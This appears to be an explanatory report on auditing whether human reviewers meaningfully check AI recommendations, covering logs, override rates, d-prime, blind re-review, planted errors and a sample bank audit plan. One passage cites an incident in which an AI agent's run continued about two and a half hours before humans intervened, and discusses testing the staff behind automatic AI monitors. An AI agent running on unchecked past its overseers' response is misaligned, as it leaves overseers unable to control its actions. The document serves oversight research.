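A minimum detection rate is of little use until somebody measures whether reviewers meet it. Audit methods range from reading the staff manual to giving reviewers cases with deliberate mistakes. The simpler methods can often show that a reviewer is not exercising judgement, but only the more demanding ones can show that a reviewer would have noticed a mistake.

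### Documents and interviews

An auditor normally starts with the organisation's documents on who reviews, how many cases they get and whether they may refuse. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit toolkit, expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and to reflect their independence in job descriptions and reporting lines. An auditor can fail a company on these documents alone, for example if the rota gives one person 400 files in a seven-hour day, which leaves 63 seconds for each file.

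Interviews can uncover unwritten rules. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the consultation draft of a guide by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), gives an example from Poland's job centres. An adviser there recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct the algorithm's profiles "because the Ministry will check it". An auditor who read only the override policy would have missed this. The AP also suggests questions that test reviewers' competence, such as how the output changes if one input changes and how often the algorithm is wrong.

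Documents and interviews don't show what reviewers do on an ordinary day. Most employers in the ICO's recruitment study believed their tools only supported human decisions, and Uber's procedure sounded thorough until a court asked about particular drivers.

### Logs and the time floor

If a log records what each reviewer opened and for how long, an auditor can compare these times with the minimum time needed to read the file. At 240 words a minute, a 600-word file takes 150 seconds to read, so a reviewer who decides after 40 seconds can't have read all of it. The auditor should count the decisions made in less than the minimum time, because an average would hide them.

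The floor allows no time for thinking, so it understates how long a proper review takes. But it can be too high for an experienced reviewer, who may rightly skip pages of standard text, so it should cover only the parts of the file that the decision requires. The AP recommends going through the process several times with reviewers, using synthetic files if necessary, to estimate how long they usually need.

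A review time below the floor is strong evidence that the reviewer didn't assess the case, but a longer time is only weak evidence that they did, because they may have spent most of it on something else. The record of opened documents helps, because a reviewer who never opened the payslip hasn't checked the applicant's income.

The auditor can also read the written reasons in bulk. If the same sentence appears under hundreds of refusals, the reviewer probably pasted it. A reason such as "the payslip shows 2,900 euros a month, not 1,900" is hard to write without looking at the payslip, unless software wrote it. The auditor should therefore check whether the reviewer opened the document the reason mentions.

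When people monitor a system instead of approving each case, an audit should mainly measure how long they take to stop it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes adding up three delays: from the AI agent's action to an automatic warning, from the warning to a human review, and from the review to a remedy. In one incident at OpenAI, the response would have looked quick from review times alone, because the warning came within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours.

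### Why override rates mislead

In 2019 the ICO published advice on human review as part of its work on an AI auditing framework. Binns and Gallo, in *Automated Decision Making*, restated existing guidance against routinely applying a system's recommendation. According to Data Protection Report, the advice also called for regular monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. These reviewers' decisions may in effect be solely automated.

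Under this advice, a reviewer's agreement with the software is a reason to ask for evidence and doesn't by itself settle whether the review was genuine. This protects careful officers whose software is nearly always right. But agreement is much easier to measure than genuine assessment, so organisations will be tempted to monitor only the override rate. The AP treats that rate as a starting point for further investigation, and a simple example shows why it can't be more than that.

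Software makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 400 are wrong. Reviewer A reads the files and overturns 300 of the wrong recommendations and 96 correct ones. Reviewer B reads nothing and overturns 4 per cent of recommendations at random, which on average means 16 wrong ones and 384 correct ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overturned | 396 | 400 |
| Override rate | 4.0% | 4.0% |
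| Wrong recommendations caught | 300 of 400 | 16 of 400 |
| Detection rate | 75% | 4% |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 96 of 9,600 | 384 of 9,600 |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 4% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 196 | 768 |

A has halved the number of wrong decisions and B has nearly doubled it, but a manager who saw only their override rates would think they were equally good. An override target would make the problem worse, because B's method is the easiest way to meet it.

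An auditor can learn much more by checking whether the overrides were right. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) lists the quality of overrides among the possible signs of a working review, along with how often reviewers escalate cases and report near misses. In a sample of 100 overrides, about 76 of A's would be correct, compared with four of B's. This check takes little work and exposes random overriding. But it doesn't reveal the errors that a reviewer let through, so someone who corrected ten obvious mistakes and missed the other 390 would get a perfect score.

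### Separating judgement from strictness

Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart, separately from how readily the person raises an alarm. The "signal" here is a wrong recommendation. The hit rate is the detection rate, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects. The usual measure is called d' ("d-prime"):

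d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50 per cent gives 0, 75 per cent gives about 0.67, and 1 per cent gives about −2.33. Reviewer A therefore has a d' of 0.67 + 2.33, or about 3.0. Reviewer B rejects recommendations at the same rate for both kinds of case, so the two terms cancel and d' is 0. Anyone who rejects recommendations at random gets 0, whether they reject 4 per cent or 60 per cent.

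A stricter colleague might catch 90 per cent of the wrong recommendations but overturn 5 per cent of the correct ones. This gives a d' of about 2.9, so the colleague is about as good as A at telling right from wrong but rejects more. The colleague catches 60 more errors than A and overturns 384 more correct recommendations. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which d' does not measure, so an audit should report both rates as well as d'.

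To calculate any of this, the auditor has to know which recommendations were wrong. An organisation's ordinary records seldom contain that information.

### Blind re-review

An auditor can have a second person decide a sample of past cases without seeing the first reviewer's decision or the machine's recommendation. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, does something similar when it examines bullets and cartridge cases. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, explain that the second examiner normally sees the first one's notes and conclusions. In a blind verification, the laboratory hides them, and the two examiners compare results only after a manager has documented both.

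Blind re-review tests reviewers on the system's real mistakes, which may be subtler than any an auditor would invent, but it is slow because most sampled cases contain no mistake. If 4 per cent of recommendations are wrong, re-reviewing 500 cases turns up about 20 errors. If the original reviewer caught 15 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 53 to 89 per cent, which is too wide to show whether the reviewer is good or mediocre.

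The second reviewer can also be wrong, or can miss the same things as the first. When everyone agrees that the recommendation was right, re-review can't show whether the original reviewer checked the file or just clicked to approve it.

### Withholding or delaying the recommendation

An auditor can measure how much the AI sways reviewers by hiding its recommendation in some randomly chosen cases. If reviewers reject 90 per cent of applicants marked red, but only 60 per cent of similar applicants when the label is hidden, the label accounts for about a third of the rejections in the first group. Random selection makes the two groups comparable.

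Hiding the algorithm's recommendation works only if the reviewer can't guess it. If an inspector receives only flagged cases, hiding the flag changes nothing, because the inspector knows that every case was flagged. The AP suggests mixing in randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, so that the inspector can't blindly trust that everyone on the list belongs there.

An auditor can learn more about each case if the reviewer records a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation and may then change it. The auditor can count how often reviewers switch and, where the right answer is known, how often they switch towards it. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used this arrangement with 12 experts who rated teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI's scores and reasons. The experts' average error on a five-point scale fell from 0.87 to 0.73, although the researcher who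 settled the correct scores had also seen the AI's comments.

A good recommendation should change some decisions, so being swayed isn't always a fault. Unless the correct answers are known, the experiment can show how much the machine influences reviewers but not whether they were right to follow it. The method also works poorly for AI agents. Someone approving a payment proposed by an agent has to see the payment, so the auditor can hide only the agent's explanation.

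### Planted errors

When there are too few known mistakes to test reviewers with, the auditor can plant errors. The auditor takes a case with an established answer, changes the AI's recommendation to a wrong one, puts the case among the reviewer's normal work and records how the reviewer responds. The ICO's toolkit lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option. The AP suggests repeating such exercises regularly.

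Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to test staff with deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents and report the share that staff override. Companies have begun to test their automatic monitors this way. But Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the employees who review what those monitors flag, even though these employees are the last line of defence if the monitors fail.

The design of a test error determines what an auditor can learn when a reviewer misses it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes an audit in which language models check restaurant recommendations. Each wrong recommendation violates exactly one of the user's criteria, and the evidence shown always includes the customer review that reveals the violation, so missing information can't explain a miss. The same principle works for human reviewers. If the screen hides the evidence, a missed error shows that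 the screen is bad, but the auditor learns nothing about the reviewer's attention. An employer should want to know about both, so it makes sense to test the reviewer with the full evidence and then with the normal screen.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a similar procedure for checking AI in science: establish the answer independently, keep a verified reference, introduce one known change, and compare the AI's responses to a neutral request and to an explicit instruction to audit. The same comparison is useful for human reviewers. Someone who finds errors when told to look for them, but not in ordinary work, has the skill but isn't using it, so more training probably won't help.

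Chance affects the result even when the design is good. If a reviewer catches 75 of 100 planted errors, the 95 per cent interval for the true detection rate runs from roughly 66 to 82 per cent. If the company has promised 80 per cent, this result is not enough to tell whether it has kept its promise. The reviewer would have to catch at least 88 of the 100 before the whole interval lay above 80 per cent.

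A reviewer who catches none of 100 errors could still have a detection rate slightly above zero. If the true rate were 3 per cent, the chance of missing all 100 would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5 per cent. Statisticians therefore put the upper limit near 3 per cent. A fairly small test is enough to expose a reviewer who reads nothing, but proving that a reviewer is good takes much longer. Dividing the test among several kinds of error makes each result less certain, because 100 errors split evenly among five kinds leave only 20 of each.

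### False guns in real suitcases

Airports have planted errors for decades. Their X-ray systems sometimes project a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag, and record whether the security officer notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 of these images, shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. The system was set to add a false threat to 2.9 per cent of bags. When an officer pressed the alarm button, the system immediately showed whether the threat was false. If it was, the officer had to examine the bag again without it.

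Researchers compared checkpoint officers' scores at detecting projected images of prohibited items with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers found 79 per cent of the real items, and those who did better on the projected images also did better in the covert tests. Performance on planted errors can therefore predict performance on the real task. But officers detected a higher share of the projected images than of the real items, so the scores overstated how well they detected real ones.

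One explanation is that some of the images look fake. In Riz à Porta and colleagues' *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 images, and about a third contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 per cent of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of those with it in a bag. An auditor who plants errors in loan files has the same problem if every false file has an unusually neat layout.

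Buser and colleagues also worked out how many tests it takes to compare individuals. They measured reliability, the share of the differences between officers' scores that reflects real differences in ability and not luck. About 100 images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Retraining somebody because of their score calls for at least 0.8. A standard formula, which fitted the airport's data well, predicts the effect of making a test k times as long:

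new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.7 and twice as many images, the result is 1.4 divided by 1.7, or about 0.82. But the airport needed more images as time went on. By the last half-year, it needed 189 to reach 0.7 and 324 to reach 0.8, because most officers scored so highly that the test barely distinguished between them. They may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the images. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* says that proficiency tests in general need items of varying difficulty to separate the best performers from the worst.

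The airport data contained no usable false-alarm rate, because officers also stop bags for legitimate reasons such as large bottles of liquid. This is a serious gap, since an officer who stopped every bag would have scored 100 per cent. An audit of AI recommendations should therefore include some that are known to be correct, or check a sample of real overrides.

### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

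The number of planted errors can change the result. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 clear ones into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1 per cent of cases. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the 50 cancers. Six of them later read all 100 images in a single laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

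The two settings differed in other ways, since the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study, but the result fits a large body of research on searching for rare things. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, so hits and false alarms both fall. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 to 1 per cent quadrupled the miss rate.

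A half-day test in which every second recommendation is wrong will overstate how well reviewers catch errors in their normal work. Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, so the auditor has to spread them over months and balance rarity against sample size. If 1 per cent of an agent's payments are wrong, planting errors in another 1 per cent doubles the error rate, but at 30 reviewed payments a day it would still take more than a year to plant 100.

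The evidence that planting errors also keeps reviewers alert is weak. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases led to no more cancer detections than having two people read each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also produced more false alarms.

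### When reviewers know about the test

People may work differently when they know they are being tested. Crime laboratories have long used open proficiency tests, in which analysts know the sample is a test. *Blind testing in firearms* reports that scholars have found these tests too easy and that analysts may behave differently while taking them. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on declared ones.

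The Houston laboratory therefore disguises its tests as real police cases. Its quality division invents a suspect and an offence, packs the evidence as the police would and sends it through the police property room. From 2015 to 2018 it submitted 973 such samples. Analysts completed 901 and identified only 51 as tests. This shows that an organisation can hide a test from experts who know the programme exists, though it takes considerable work.

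Reviewers should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones. Secretly testing employees would damage trust, and the AP warns that monitoring reviewers can make them less willing to question an algorithm openly. Knowing about the tests may make reviewers more careful, which is good as long as the tests continue. If an office stops testing after certification, its reviewers no longer work under the conditions that the auditor measured.

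### Harm to real people

A planted error must not cause anyone to lose a loan or miss a diagnosis. Evans and colleagues gave their test mammograms fictitious names and kept those mammograms from being officially interpreted. If a radiologist tried to enter a final abnormal report, the system revealed that the case was a test. In Houston, the quality division uses volunteers' fingerprints and limits its tests to property and other non-violent crimes, because analysts search for prints from those crimes only in the local database. Otherwise, a volunteer's prints could end up in a national police database as evidence from an invented crime.

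An employer should likewise invent applicants instead of attaching false recommendations to real ones. The system must then block anything that would normally follow an approval, such as a rejection letter, a payment or an enquiry to a credit agency. Tests can also lead reviewers to overlook real problems. Buser and colleagues warn that officers who meet threats only as projected images may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no projected threat. A reviewer who suspects a mistake and learns that the file isn't a test should still follow it up, because the mistake may be real.

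### Cases with no agreed answer

An auditor can plant an error only where people agree on the correct answer. Dong and colleagues planted 34 wrong scores and had to discard eight, for reasons including disagreement among the experts about the right score. Judging teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, as are many of the decisions that people most want a human to make.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a hiring tool that selects 30 per cent of female candidates and 40 per cent of male ones. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which may count as unfair by the provider's own measure. But the reviewer or their supervisor will often decide whether this result is unfair, which makes it hard to show that automation bias influenced the reviewer's answer.

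For such decisions, an auditor can change a relevant fact without claiming to know the right outcome. Two invented applications might be identical except that one explains an eight-year career gap. The auditor gives the two versions to different managers and compares their decisions and reasons. If nobody who received the explanation mentions it, the managers probably didn't consider it. A manager may consider the explanation and still reject the applicant, and the auditor should not mark that as an error.

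### Weapons

Nobody can test officers by planting a civilian in a real list of targets, because an officer who missed the error could get that person killed. Armed forces can run this test only in exercises, where officers know no one will die. Officers may be more careful there because superiors are watching, or less careful because nothing is at stake, and nobody can tell how far the two effects cancel out.

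Exercises are more informative when combined with operational logs. Suppose officers in an exercise catch 80 per cent of wrongly identified targets when they have ten minutes for each, but 10 per cent when they have 20 seconds. If the logs from a campaign show that most approvals took about 20 seconds, the 80 per cent rate is irrelevant to that campaign. This comparison requires an army to keep the logs and let somebody outside the chain of command read them. A blind re-review of past strikes would provide more direct evidence, but the strikes with the least information are the hardest to reconstruct.

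### Who pays the auditor

An audited company usually chooses its auditor, pays the fee and decides what the auditor may see. The Houston laboratory reduces this conflict of interest by having a separate quality division prepare the tests and report directly to executive management. That protects the division from pressure by the heads of the laboratory sections, but not by executives who would prefer favorable results.

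What outside auditors can find depends on the access they get. Pistillo and colleagues write that in the most extensive independent assessment of an AI company so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish auditors who can only query a system from those who can also inspect its internal workings or the company's code, documents and test results. Similarly, an auditor of human review who can plant errors but can't read the logs, or who can read the logs but can't plant errors, will miss things that the other kind of access would reveal.

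A regulator could assign auditors from an approved list, with a fee that doesn't depend on the result. If the company chooses the auditor, the contract should at least let the auditor publicly report any refusal of access or change of scope.

### An audit plan for one lender

Eight loan officers at a bank review the refusals that its software recommends, about 10,000 a quarter. Each officer gets roughly 20 files a day and has 15 minutes per file. The bank believes about 4 per cent of the recommendations are wrong. An audit over one quarter could run as follows.

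1. Fix the claim. Before any testing, the auditor and the bank write down that the officers catch at least 80 per cent of clear factual errors and wrongly overturn no more than 2 per cent of correct recommendations.
2. Check the conditions. The auditor compares the workload with the staff available, then interviews all eight officers privately and asks what happened after their most recent overrides.
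3. Read last quarter's logs. For a typical file of 600 words, the auditor treats a decision made in under 150 seconds, or without opening the applicant's own documents, as unreviewed unless the officer can explain it. If there are many of these, the audit can stop here and the bank has failed.
4. Plant 200 invented applications, 25 per officer. Each contains one error that the file reveals, such as a misread income or a debt that belongs to somebody with the same name. This raises the share of wrong recommendations from 4 to about 6 per cent. The system blocks all letters and credit enquiries for these files.
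5. Hide the recommendation in 250 randomly chosen real refusals, mixed with 250 applications that the software would have approved. The officers decide, then see the recommendation and can reconsider before the bank tells the applicant.
6. Have officers from another branch re-review 100 overrides and 300 accepted refusals without seeing the original decisions.

The officers must catch at least 172 of the 200 planted errors for the whole interval to lie above 80 per cent. They may need to catch a few more if one or two people account for most of the misses, because the calculation assumes that the results are independent.

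Auditors can estimate the false-alarm rate from the overrides with less effort than by planting correct files. If the officers made 396 overrides and 24 of the 100 re-reviewed ones were mistaken, they wrongly overturned about 95 correct recommendations, or 1 per cent. Allowing for chance, the figure lies between about 0.7 and 1.4 per cent, which meets the limit. Auditors can use the 300 accepted refusals to check whether officers are missing real errors that look nothing like the planted ones.

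The extra files take about 210 hours at 15 minutes each, compared with 2,500 hours of ordinary review. That is manageable for a bank but would be a burden for a lender with one loan officer.

The remedy should depend on where the officers fail. If they miss debts that belong to other people but catch misread incomes, the bank should probably change how the screen displays credit records. If they do badly only in busy weeks, it needs more officers or fewer files. Until it has fixed the problem and repeated the test, the bank should treat the refusals as solely automated, which in the EU means it needs one of the exceptions in Article 22.

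The quarter's results can be used to assess the office but not individual officers, because 25 planted errors per officer are far too few to rank them. If the tests continue at the same rate, each officer will have faced 100 planted errors after a year. By the airport's figures, 100 is enough to compare groups of officers but not to justify sending one officer for retraining, so decisions about individuals should wait for about another year of results.
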